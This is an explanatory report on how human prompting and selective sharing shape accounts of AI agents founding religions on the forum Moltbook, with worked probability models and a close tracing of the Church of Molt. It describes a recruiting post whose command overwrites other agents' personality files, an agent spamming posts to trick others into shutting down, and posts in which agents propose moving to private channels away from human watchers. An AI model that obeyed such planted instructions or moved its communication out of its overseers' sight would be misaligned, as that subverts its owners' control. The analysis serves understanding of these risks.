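# Human seeding and selection bias in reports of religions invented by AI

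## How an AI agent's religious post is made and reaches the public

Since 2024 journalists and social media users have reported several times that AI systems invent religions on their own. These systems are large language models, programs that generate text by predicting how a given text continues. People who make the claim usually cite three cases. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a language model with its own account on the social network X, drew a following with a mock gospel based on an obscene internet meme. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that copies of its model Claude, left to talk to each other without a particular task, tended to drift into spiritual language. In January 2026 a post on Moltbook, a new internet forum for AI agents, announced the Church of Molt, whose lobster-themed religion is called Crustafarianism.

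Readers can't tell just by looking at these cases how much of the religious text came from the models and how much came from the people who prompted them, chose what to show and passed it on. Separating the two requires knowing how such a post is made. Moltbook is the best place to study this, because researchers have collected millions of its posts and archived many versions of its instructions.

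### Agents, owners and the forum

An agent is a language model running in software that lets it act, for instance by posting online, without a human message each time. Its owner is the person who sets it up, writes its instructions and can prompt it at any time. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He had called it Clawdbot, after Claude, and then Moltbot before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) that the project had more than 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by that day.

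OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer and takes orders through ordinary messaging apps. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on a few plain text files. SOUL.md holds its personality and standing instructions. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes "have opinions" and "be genuinely helpful" among its principles. Each add-on package, called a skill, includes a file named SKILL.md. In discussions of Moltbook, "SKILL.md" usually means the forum's own file, which explains how to use the site and suggests what to post. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist, without a message from the owner.

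The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site is laid out like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in topic communities called submolts, and humans may watch. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). That is about 88 agents per owner. The site set no limit on registrations, so a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

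### From the owner's setup to the published text

The owner installs OpenClaw, connects it to a model such as Claude or GPT, and fills in SOUL.md. To put the agent on Moltbook, the owner sends it a link to the forum's skill file. The agent downloads the file, registers an account and returns a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership with a public post on X. Willison, who described these steps two days after the launch, also quoted the instruction that makes the agent return. It adds an entry to the heartbeat checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch another file from Moltbook's server and follow it.

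Each visit follows a short routine, which *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed from archived copies of the forum's files. The agent checks the feed, perhaps comments on something, perhaps writes a post of its own, and stops until the next visit. On 5 February the operators cut the interval between visits from four hours to thirty minutes.

The model writes a post by continuing a single text that contains the owner's personality file, the forum's checklist, other agents' latest posts and any recent message from the owner. The software then sends the result to a submolt under the agent's name. Readers see only that result. The configuration files stay on the owner's private machine, and nobody can inspect them from Moltbook, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out.

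Strictly speaking, no post on Moltbook is free of human input, because even an agent whose owner is asleep works from text that people wrote. Posts differ in how specific that text was and whether it had anything to do with religion.

### How a human can shape the post

A person has the most complete control over an agent's post when they write it themselves, without using the model. Agents post through a programming interface, which lets software send commands to the site, and each account has a key for it. Anyone who holds the key can also send those commands by hand, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that nothing in the design prevented this. For a few days, an exposed database also made the keys of other people's agents accessible. The Associated Press story *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) mentions humans who appeared to be posing as AI.

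An owner can also write all or most of a post and tell the agent to publish it, so the model adds little to the text. The model writes more when the owner only assigns a topic. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, describes this as an ordinary use of the site, where a person can tell the agent what to post about and how to deal with other agents. For example, an owner might tell an agent to found a religion and recruit followers. The model may then invent all the names, doctrines and scripture, and these may surprise the owner, but the idea of founding a religion came from the owner.

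A persona influences posts less directly than an instruction to write one. An owner who writes in SOUL.md that the agent is a mystic, or a prophet who loves the sea, hasn't requested any specific post. The agent may then produce sermons for weeks on its own schedule, and the owner can truthfully say that nobody prompted any of them.

The platform also suggests what to post, and its suggestions come from a human who has never met the agent. Li lists three from SKILL.md: an agent might describe a job it did for its owner that day, bring a hard problem to the others, or "start a discussion about AI/agent life". None of them mentions religion, but the last pushes agents towards questions about memory, identity and existence, which are close to religion. By Li's count, only 2.46% of 226,938 posts recognisably followed one of the three suggestions, and 1.37% took up the one about AI life. The forum's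 wording spread much further, however. The phrase "my human", which is also in SKILL.md, appeared in 17.2% of content from the days before the site went offline on 31 January. Zerhoudi and colleagues found an even clearer sign of the platform's influence. Every sample command for posting, in all the archived versions, used the submolt "general", and 63.4% of all posts ended up there.

The weakest influence is a cue in what the agent happens to read, such as a lobster-themed name. An agent that runs on Moltbot, formerly Clawdbot, and posts on the site Moltbook has references to claws and moulting in its input before anyone mentions religion. Crustafarian doctrine draws on the same material, including for its tenet that the heartbeat is prayer. Nobody chose the names to start a church, and calling them a religious instruction would be a stretch, but they largely explain why the animal was a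 lobster.

Posts by other agents are also cues, and some are strong. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a paper on ideas that spread from agent to agent, reproduces a Crustafarian recruiting post addressed to other agents. The post urges them to carry the "Clawspel" to other chat servers and to treat any agent asking about memory or purpose as a chance to recruit. It also includes an installation command that overwrites the reader's SOUL.md with church material, so that text an agent had only read would become its persona. The attempt seems to have failed, since fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. The paper adds that some of the spread may have happened through a human operator who took an interest in the website.

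This order runs from the most control over a single post, held by the key-holder, to the least, held by the lobster. Ranking by how many posts each affects would nearly reverse it. Dictating a sermon affects one post, while a line in SKILL.md goes to every agent that joins.

### From the forum to the newspaper

A published post has almost no readers outside the forum. Whether the public hears of it depends on several more steps, and people take most of them.

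Upvotes are the first filter, since Moltbook ranks posts partly by votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) examined more than four million posts and found the heavy-tailed pattern familiar from human forums, in which a few items get a great deal of attention and most get almost none. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. In Li's data, posts on the topics suggested in SKILL.md averaged 38 upvotes, 4.9 times the average for other posts, which was below 8. Part of that gap probably reflects the poor quality of the other posts, since Li's keyword test flagged 52.5% of them as promotional, compared with 16.6% of those on suggested topics. Whatever the cause, visitors see musings on the life of an AI higher on the page than their share of all posts would put them.

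Next, someone takes a screenshot of the post. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the posts that spread widest seemed to show agents noticing that humans were watching them and proposing to move to private channels. Willison browsed Moltbook in its first week and picked out different posts. He dismissed the musings on consciousness as "the expected science fiction slop" and reproduced, among other things, an agent's account of how it had learned to operate an Android phone by remote control. A reader who saw only the widely shared posts would form a quite different idea of what agents do on Moltbook from a reader who saw only Willison's selection.

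Reposting brings a screenshotted post to a much larger audience. *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, an article in the Russian magazine Afisha Daily, reports that a Moltbook post shared by a user on X drew over two million views. The post was a joke, unrelated to religion, about an owner who asks for a short summary of a 47-page document, receives an excellent one, and asks whether it could be shorter. Funny and alarming posts spread well on X, and a church of lobsters is a little of both.

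The press then reports the posts. In the headline of Huamani's story, agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". The opening lines mention humans posing as AI, but someone who reads only the headline won't see this reason to doubt the claim.

Each retelling puts readers further from the original evidence. The Afisha Daily article takes its account of Crustafarianism from Yahoo Tech, which relies on one owner's statement that his agent devised the faith while he slept. A Russian reader is therefore at least three steps from the evidence, which is an interested party's claim about his own machine. Retellings do sometimes include doubts about the agents' role. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, a Bengali newspaper piece credited to the BBC, repeats that some agents have started founding religions, but also asks how much of this they did on their own initiative.

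### Seeding, selection and model tendency

This report divides these influences into seeding, selection and model tendency. Seeding is a human action that puts religious content, or a strong cue for it, into an AI system's input or output. Dictating a sermon is seeding, as is putting a prophet in SOUL.md, but the name Moltbot alone hardly counts. Selection is any step after the text exists that makes some of it more likely to be seen than the rest. Model tendency is the rate at which a model produces religious content without being asked or cued to.

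A model's own tendency, human seeding and selection can all contribute to the same religious post, though people often argue as if only one could explain it. Suppose an agent writes a hundred posts, two of which would be religious without any encouragement. Its owner adds a line to SOUL.md about seeking the sacred in code, and the number rises to ten. The owner then shares the best of the ten on X. The public sees that post because the owner selected it, and seeding accounts for eight of the ten candidates. The other two come from the model's own tendency, but the text of the shared post does not show whether it is one of them. These figures are invented. To get real ones, someone has to count the posts that nobody shared and run the model without the added line.

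### Moltbook since its sale

Moltbook now belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the agreement on 10 March 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that the parties did not disclose the price. As part of the deal, Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, quotes Meta's hope that the deal "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". The forum has kept running since, and Charles and Gherman (2026) discuss it as an active site in their November 2026 article *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*.

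The site's size depends on whether one counts all listed agents, accounts that have posted, or agents verified by a human. A week before the sale, the site listed 2,852,409 agents and 1,772,183 posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts from 27 January to 9 March and found only 120,811 accounts that had written any. In June, the site's front page listed 206,839 of its roughly 2.9 million agents as verified by a human.

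When Moltbook launched, it could not check whether a poster was a machine. In February 2026 the operators added a check that does the reverse of the usual test for keeping bots out. Before a new post becomes visible, the poster must solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem written in garbled text, which a language model can do within the time limit far more easily than a person can. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the puzzle first appeared in the forum's instructions on 25 February. In the following week the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it clearly did not stop the spam.

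The arithmetic puzzle hinders a person who types posts by hand, unless they think to pass the question to a chatbot. Other forms of seeding are unaffected, because when an owner orders a sermon, the agent solves the puzzle and posts the sermon itself.

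## How selection can make rare content look common

Owners can make religion look common by telling their agents to write sermons, and people who never use an agent can do the same by choosing which posts to share.

Suppose that a share p of all posts on a forum is religious, and that people are k times as likely to pass on a religious post as any other. Religious posts then make up this share of what the public sees:

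pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If p = 0.5%, then 1,000 of every 200,000 posts are religious and 199,000 are not. If people pass on one in a thousand ordinary posts, the public sees 199 of them. With k = 200, people pass on religious posts at 200 times that rate, or one in five, so the public sees 200 of them. About half the posts the public sees are therefore religious, although only one in 200 posts on the forum is.

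Both inputs are illustrative. The value of p is close to the 0.51% that Li counted for Crustafarianism in Moltbook's first days, but k is a guess that makes the sum come out neatly. Other values give these results:

| Religious share of all posts (p) | Share seen if k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% | 50.1% |
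| 5% | 5% | 34.5% | 72.5% | 91.3% |

A preference of 200 to 1 can arise without any one person being that partial. The voters, the person who takes the screenshot, the accounts that repost it and the editor who runs the story each choose only among posts that survived the previous step, so their preferences multiply. If religious posts have an advantage of 3.8 to 1 at each of these four steps, the combined advantage is slightly more than 200 to 1.

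The formula is a form of Bayes's theorem, which also applies to medical screening. The statistics magazine Significance (2025) gives the example of a test for breast cancer, in a group where about 0.5% of the women screened have the disease. The test detects 85% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. A woman with cancer is therefore 8.5 times as likely to test positive, and with k = 8.5 the formula shows that about 4% of positive results are real cancers. People tend to answer 85% because they neglect the base rate, here the 0.5%. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants read a description of a randomly chosen person and judged whether the person was an engineer or a lawyer. People who judge mainly by resemblance to a typical engineer ignore how many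 engineers the group contains.

A reader of Moltbook screenshots has to work backwards from the share seen to the share produced, which requires a rough estimate of k.

### What gets a post noticed

Some selection happens on Moltbook before any human takes a screenshot. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) measured how unevenly attention was spread across 28,683 posts, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (total concentration). It was 0.68 for upvotes and 0.91 for comments. The paper suggests that the site's "hot" page contributes to this inequality by showing busy posts to more agents.

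Religious posts have some advantages in attracting attention that are unrelated to religion. Sermons and scriptures tend to be long, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 84.8% of posts of 500 words or more drew any engagement, compared with 16.6% of posts of ten words or fewer. Subject matters as well. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* found that, among posts about science, those on the sociology and ethnography of AI agents drew 3.8 times as many comments as the others. A church for agents is a related subject, though the comparison did not include it. Comments are also an imperfect guide to which posts rise on the page. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the heartbeat routine told agents to comment but never explicitly to upvote, and some posts collected thousands of comments and almost no votes.

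*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first nine days, reports a larger gap. Posts that its detector flagged as attacks, a category that includes calls for agents to break free of humans, had a mean score of 309.3, against 51.3 for normal posts. But the mean for flagged posts includes four with scores between 585,886 and 730,718, and one agent had published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The sixfold gap may therefore be due more to vote manipulation than to voters' preferences.

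The available research on the steps that people take measured only human content. *Good Friends, Bad News* (2011) summarises a study by Berger and Milkman of the New York Times list of most-emailed articles. Emotional articles were more likely to make the list. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, but anger and anxiety also improved an article's chances. The same paper mentions the idea that people pass on "pets, sex and the absurd" because such material reliably produces a feeling to share. A church of lobsters fits the absurd category. *Dissecting the Meme Magic* (2021) reviews research that adds other factors, including surprise, interest, timing, the poster's network and chance.

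Most content doesn't spread widely, whatever its subject. Haralabopoulos, Anagnostopoulos and Zeadally (2017), in *Viral content propagation in Online Social Networks*, followed material from Reddit to Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and the image host Imgur, and found a low overall probability of going viral. A low starting rate allows k, the multiple by which a topic is more likely to spread, to be large. If people shared one ordinary post in five, no topic could be more than five times as likely to be shared, but if they share one in a thousand, a topic can be 200 times as likely to be shared and still go unshared four times out of five.

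People who take screenshots have little reason to pick a typical post. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists motives including making a joke, adding a comment, preserving evidence of a post that someone may delete, and sharing a post on another platform. Some screenshots then circulate in private messaging groups, where researchers can hardly count them.

News coverage of deaths shows how far editors' choices can depart from frequency. For 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared each cause's share of deaths with its share of articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16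 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. For any topic that editors favour, this ratio is smaller than k. In the worked example above, a k of 200 raises religion from 0.5% to 50%, a ratio of only 100.

So a k in the hundreds is plausible for news, although we can't assume that a figure for terrorism applies to AI religions. The comparison also showed that the three outlets chose much the same causes despite their political differences. When ten newspapers report the same AI religion, they add little evidence that such religions are common, because their editors probably share a sense of what makes a story.

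### Allowing for the filter

Readers could in principle correct for all this if they knew how the examples reached them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

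If the speaker had chosen those three flips before seeing any results, the probability that the coin is biased towards heads is 89%. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker wanted the coin to look biased towards heads and named any three heads, it is 59%, not much higher than the initial 50%. A screenshot of a sermon attributed to an AI agent is usually closest to this last case. An agent may well have written the sermon, but somebody picked it because it was a sermon.

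Many people don't correct for selection. In Enke's experiments in *What You See Is All There Is*, participants estimated an average from a selected sample, and a substantial fraction just averaged what they saw. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) adds that most of Enke's participants either ignored the selection completely or allowed for it fully. It also argues that explicit reminders of the missing data should make the mistake less common. *Beware of samples!* (2000) gives a more general explanation, that people lack the ability to notice and control for how their samples arise. These papers concern human judgement in general, and none of them used AI output.

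### When it happens again

A second and third report of an AI religion make the first look less like a fluke. How much weight the repetition should carry depends on how many agents had the chance to invent a religion.

Suppose one agent in 10,000 founds a religion, again an illustrative figure. Zhang and colleagues counted 27,269 agents in their nine days of data. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one founder is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^27,269, or about 93%, and the expected number is 2.7. By 29 March *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) had recorded 175,036 agents, enough for 17 or 18 founders at the same rate. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one founder in this larger group would be 83%. With 17 or 18 founders, a newspaper could report a new AI religion every few days for two months, even though 9,999 agents in 10,000 had not founded one.

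The Slate Star Codex blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) shows how persuasive such a series can be. It begins with a long list of real crimes by cardiologists, from needless surgery to hiring a hitman, and then admits that the author picked the profession more or less at random. If one person in a thousand is a robber, a country of a billion people provides a million true stories about robbers, but those stories don't show whether robbery is more common there than elsewhere. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* argues that ten anecdotes about bad behaviour in a village of 100 people are informative, but ten from a world of ten billion are almost no evidence about the people in it.

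The assumption of independence does not quite hold for Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 3,734 agents, 13.7% of the total. Without those agents, the probability is still about 90%. But if the 27,269 agents behaved as groups of ten identical copies, there would be only about 2,727 separate chances, and the probability would fall to 24%. Agents also read each other's posts, so a church that appears after Crustafarianism may be an imitation rather than an independent case.

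Repetition is much stronger evidence that content is common when there are few attempts. If one run in 10,000 produced a religion, the chance of getting two in ten independent runs would be about one in two million, so that result would be good reason to conclude that the rate is higher.

### Three explanations for the same headlines

To include seeding in the formula, we split p into the religious posts that agents write without a religious prompt and those that owners asked for or cued. Very different mixtures of the two can produce the same public impression. The table below uses invented inputs, and in every column half of what the public sees is religious.

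| | Strong tendency, weak filters | Weak tendency, strong filters | Weak tendency, prompting and strong filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious share of unprompted posts | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Religious share of all posts, with any prompting | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Advantage in sharing (k) | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| Prediction for 1,000 unprompted runs | about 200 religious | about 5 | about 1 |
| Prediction for a count of the whole platform | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
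| Prediction for the origin of viral cases | agents that nobody asked | agents that nobody asked | an owner's prompt in four cases out of five |

Counting the religious posts on the whole platform would quickly show whether the tendency is strong, because a share of 20% is hard to confuse with one of 0.5%, but it wouldn't establish whether owners prompted the few religious posts. To find that out, someone has to trace the posts to their origin or run the models without a religious prompt. This takes many runs, because a model that produces religious content 0.1% of the time would produce none in a hundred runs about nine times out of ten, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never does. The runs also have to resemble the conditions on the forum, since a model may behave differently in a long open conversation than in a brief visit to Moltbook.

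Tracing the origins of viral cases is also biased, since it exaggerates the human role. An owner who told an AI to invent a religion will be looking out for the result and is likely to publicise it, while an unprompted sermon may go unread on the forum. Suppose that owners prompted half of all religious posts, and that these posts were five times as likely to go viral as the rest. Someone who examined only viral cases would then trace five in six to a prompt, rather than half.

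### Limits of the argument

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any k, so selection can publicize a sermon but cannot explain how it came to be written. Unless a person typed or dictated the text, a single religious post shows that some model can produce such content in some setting. Yudkowsky's essay warns against using the existence of a filter as a reason to dismiss any unwelcome evidence, and LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* says that such evidence can be very misleading but is still useful with care.

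Rare content can still be important. Zhang and colleagues searched all posts and comments for leaked passwords, exposed instructions and similar security problems and found 25,376 possible cases. A single agent accounted for more than 8,000 of them, which an average over 27,269 agents would have hidden. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* recommends ignoring most anecdotes, but notes that engineers who run very large computer systems have to plan for extremely rare faults, because at that scale they do occur and one can be enough to cause a breakdown. Whether a rare AI religion is important in this way depends on what its followers do, for instance whether they overwrite other agents' files.

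Selection may also change what the model tends to write. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), people have curated much of the AI-generated material on the web, and developers train later models partly on web data. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that repeatedly training a model on outputs people picked moves it towards what those people like. If they like robot scripture, their choices could make later models somewhat more likely to write it. The proof doesn't show whether this has happened with religion.

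Religion is only one of many topics that would have made a headline. If there are 20 strange things an agent might do, each with a chance of one in 100,000 per agent, then among 27,269 agents the chance of seeing a particular one is 24%, but the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is 99.6%. Someone who decides what is remarkable after reading the posts has a 99.6% chance of finding something, but can easily describe the find as if the chance had been 24%.

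A fair test compares religion with other striking topics. If people are equally likely to pass on two topics, the ratio between them in public should match the ratio on the forum. In the days before Moltbook's shutdown on 31 January, Li's keyword searches found Crustafarianism in 0.51% of content, hostility to humans in 0.43% and talk of a secret language in 0.75%. Some keyword lists catch more of their topic than others, so the order of the three means little. But these figures give no evidence that agents were drawn to Crustafarianism more than to the other two topics, which also made headlines.

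## Tracing individual AI religions to the people behind them

Tracing a religion means following it back to its first post and, if possible, to the instructions behind that post. Crustafarianism is a good first case because its founding post and website are public and the founding agent's owner has given his account of what happened.

### The first day of the Church of Molt

At 20:40 UTC on 29 January 2026, the day after Moltbook opened, an agent called Memeothy announced the Church of Molt in a post that said "63 Prophet seats remain". The church had reserved seats for the first 64 agents to join, so Memeothy had apparently already taken one. The church's website listed five tenets: memory is sacred, the soul is mutable, serve without subservience, the heartbeat is prayer, and context is consciousness. (A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time.) Its creation story,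 which began "In the beginning was the Prompt", parodied the openings of John's Gospel and Genesis.

The agent's owner, rk, said that the agent had built the religion "while I slept" and had gathered 43 prophets. The remaining prophet seats seem to have filled soon afterwards. According to the description of a crypto token on Solflare's *Crustafarianism (CRUST) price today*, the religion had 64 prophets and 42 verses of scripture in less than 24 hours. When Moltbook was four days old, the essayist Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the church was still running, with adherents in the double or triple digits. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026), published in June, gives the website's own figure as 1,061.

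Anyone can read the post and the website, but we have only rk's word that the agent thought of the religion on its own, without being told to, while its owner was asleep.

rk's claim is hard to judge from the time of the post, because whether he was likely to be asleep at 20:40 UTC depends on where he was. It was mid-afternoon in New York, late evening in Berlin and shortly before six in the morning in Tokyo. The post also said how many seats remained, which suggests that the agent or its owner had already planned the church. "While I slept" could be true of the recruiting, which went on for hours after the post, but not cover the earlier period when someone decided to found a church.

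### Which steps needed a person

An agent could have done much of the work, but some steps depended on accounts or money that a person had to provide.

| Step | What it takes | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook account | Registration, then a confirming post on X | The owner is supposed to confirm |
| Domain name | An account with a registrar and a way to pay | Someone has to give the agent access to both, or buy the name |
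| Hosting | A server or cloud account | Someone has to open the account, after which an agent can put a site online |
| Website and joining script | Code and text | Not needed |
| Doctrine and founding post | Text | Not needed, though an owner can assign or dictate either |
| Crypto token | A digital wallet and usually a small fee | Anyone with a wallet can do it, connected to the church or not |

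Soon after the website appeared, sceptical programmers offered a simpler explanation, that rk had registered the domain, made the web page, and then set up an agent with very specific instructions to act as the first pope. Others replied that an agent connected to a cloud account could do all of this from the command line, although giving it that access would be unwise for the person whose credit card was attached.

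The sceptics' weaker argument was that agents don't start themselves and that a model run repeatedly on an empty prompt would never found a church. OpenClaw's heartbeat does start the agent, and the prompt is never empty, because it contains SOUL.md and the forum's checklist. But the heartbeat doesn't help rk's case much either, because an owner could tell an agent in the evening to found a religion and truthfully say he was asleep when the timer started it overnight.

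People who believed rk's story pointed to Anthropic's reports of spiritual talk between copies of Claude. Sceptics answered that somebody had connected those copies and told them to talk. The reports make it more plausible that a model would supply religious language without being asked, but talking about cosmic unity is very different from registering a domain and setting up a membership system with a fixed number of seats.

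A few private records would settle most of the dispute: the messages rk sent his agent from the day he installed it, the SOUL.md file from before the founding post, and the session log, which would show each command the agent ran and when. The receipt for the domain would also help. None of these records is publicly known. Alexander searched X for people discussing their agents' prompts and found a few examples, but connected none of them to the church.

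rk isn't the only owner to have told a story like this. An agent called samaltman left spam on hundreds of Moltbook posts, trying to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Its owner claimed that he had asked it to save the environment and that it had gone rogue. Alexander didn't believe him, partly because the campaign was far beyond anything he had seen other agents of this kind do. Both owners had something to gain, since "my agent founded a religion" is a much better story if nobody asked it to.

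Moltbook's confirmation step can't prove who wrote a post. One account on the forum claimed to be Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the real Grok account on X had confirmed it. Someone later admitted to arranging this through what they called an exploit. Astral Codex Ten points out that the exploit may have been as simple as asking Grok on X to repeat a sentence.

### A second founder

Accounts differ on who founded the church. Alexander names Memeothy as its First Prophet. Hyde credits an agent called RenBot, which took the title "the Shellbreaker", with founding it. The Sunday Guardian names RenBot as the author of a scripture called the Book of Molt.

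RenBot's doctrine also differs from the one on the church's website. The Sunday Guardian lists RenBot's tenets as follows: memory is sacred, the shell is mutable, the congregation is the cache (a store of data kept for quick reuse), persistence comes before truncation, and agents should learn in public. Only the first two closely match the website's tenets. Hyde also reports three shells, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath of prophets, and quotes RenBot describing the whole as "a practical myth".

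RenBot most likely joined a faith that already existed and wrote its own version. Hyde reports that RenBot "accepted the mantle" of Shellbreaker, which sounds more like taking up a role than inventing one. But two agents surrounded by the same lobster names might instead have arrived at similar ideas separately.

Either way, rk's claim covers only part of what people quote as Crustafarian scripture. He can describe what he told Memeothy, but he has no way of knowing what RenBot's owner asked for.

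### How agents joined

The website had one button for agents and another for humans. It gave owners a ready-made message for asking their agents to visit the site, learn about Crustafarianism, install the church's skill and run a joining script. An early version of the script rewrote the agent's configuration and its SOUL.md. The new text described the agent as awakened and a member of the congregation, and set out the five tenets.

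Joining therefore took one command, and the agent did not have to find the doctrine convincing. Whoever wrote the script supplied the religious seed for any sermon the agent preached afterwards, and the owner let it in by passing on the message.

A person could presumably also join without an agent, by typing the command by hand. The Church of Molt's skill file lists only one required program, curl, which sends requests to web servers from the command line. The joining script registers whoever runs it as a prophet if seats remain, and otherwise as an ordinary member of the congregation. Early visitors to the website also saw a pop-up of the kind people use to show that a site will run a stranger's code. It came from the part of the site that served the scripture, so somebody had probably submitted code as a verse.

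The figure of 1,061 adherents is therefore best read as a count of registrations. One owner can register several agents, and a registered agent may never mention the church again. By the token's own figures, 64 prophets had produced 42 verses by the end of the first day, so at least 22 prophets had written nothing, unless some verses had several authors.

Growth slowed sharply after the first day. If the church had 64 members on 30 January and 1,061 by the middle of June, it gained about seven a day in between. Even if all 1,061 were separate verified agents, they made up only one in 195 of the verified agents that Moltbook listed in June. The limited number of prophet seats, the church's publicity outside the forum, or both may have caused the initial rush.

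Most recruits probably did not come from agents preaching to each other. The few posts that *Mind Viruses* found spreading the installation command could hardly explain a thousand registrations unless each was very persuasive. An owner who had heard about the church and forwarded the ready-made message for fun would leave no trace on Moltbook. The website was clearly designed for such owners, but we don't know how many there were.

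### Who issued the token

Money is an obvious motive for inventing a religion, and people discussing the Church of Molt in its first days were already sharing a link to a token called CRUST on Solana, a blockchain popular for joke currencies. A description on DEX Screener, a site that tracks such tokens, calls it the church's official token. Zerion's *Crustafarianism (CRUST)* lists a second CRUST on a different blockchain, Base.

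The listings give no issuer or launch date for either token. The Solana token's description on Solflare, which mentions 64 prophets and 42 verses, seems to describe the end of the church's first day. Its description on DEX Screener must be later, because it cites coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian and claims more than 1,000 verses. However, an issuer can write or change a description after the launch, so these details are better evidence of when the descriptions were written than of when the token launched.

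Anyone can create a token and call it official. The address of the Solana CRUST token ends in "pump", as addresses from the launch site Pump.fun usually do, and creating a token there takes a few minutes. So CRUST is good evidence that somebody hoped to profit from the church, but that person may have had nothing to do with rk. Recent profits can't have been large, because Solflare lists the token's total market value at about $27,700 and a day's trading at less than $23.

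Human involvement is easier to see with Shellraiser, an agent that declared itself king of Moltbook. Its post received 316,416 upvotes, which Alexander reckoned was more than the number of agents on the site, and a coin named after it reached a nominal value of $4.35 million. Alexander doubted that figure but was sure that a human had organised the campaign.

### Alexander's test

It may be impossible to find out whether an agent means what it writes. Alexander suggests asking instead whether a post has real causes and effects outside the text.

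To illustrate a cause, he describes an agent that complains about having to work on a cryptocurrency site. We can check whether it is working on one, and whether it complains more when the project has many bugs. If the owner later lets it choose between a crypto site and an online shop, we can also see whether it avoids the crypto site. If so, "the agent is annoyed by the crypto project" is a fair summary of its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything.

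To illustrate effects, he imagines a religion that forbids agents to use software tools on the Sabbath, and asks whether its followers actually stop, in their ordinary work as well as on Moltbook. He compares this to a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair who goes on to raise a horde, rob the bank and overthrow the mayor. At that point it no longer matters much whether the man is still playing.

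The Church of Molt partly passes this test. Its doctrines refer to real features of an agent's situation, such as losing context and being woken by a heartbeat. But anyone who has used OpenClaw for a week knows about these features, so either a person or an agent could have written the doctrines. The church also had a real effect outside the forum when its script changed other agents' personality files, but the script could have installed any text. A better test would be whether agents work differently after converting, for instance by refusing orders more often in the name of serving without subservience.

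The test also doesn't measure seeding, because a religion could have large effects or none whether an owner ordered it or an agent invented it by itself.

### Why Alexander doubted rk

Alexander found the Molt Church "a bit more playful, a bit more, uh, fake" than Emergence, another religion on the forum. He compared Emergence to deism or Buddhism and the Molt Church to Catholicism. Emergence's founder, TokhyAgent, left invitations to join on hundreds of posts. Alexander also saw many smaller faiths, most of which never caught on.

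Alexander's main reason for suspecting human help was how long the two larger religions, Crustafarianism and Emergence, lasted. Claude Opus 4.5, the model he had in mind, had a time horizon of about four hours, meaning it could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a person that long. In four hours a person could think up a religion and write a manifesto, but could not build a church. By its fourth day, the forum was full of abandoned projects, but Crustafarianism and Emergence were still going. Alexander suspected intervention, "maybe divine, more likely human". He said that he doubted rk's account but had no conclusive evidence.

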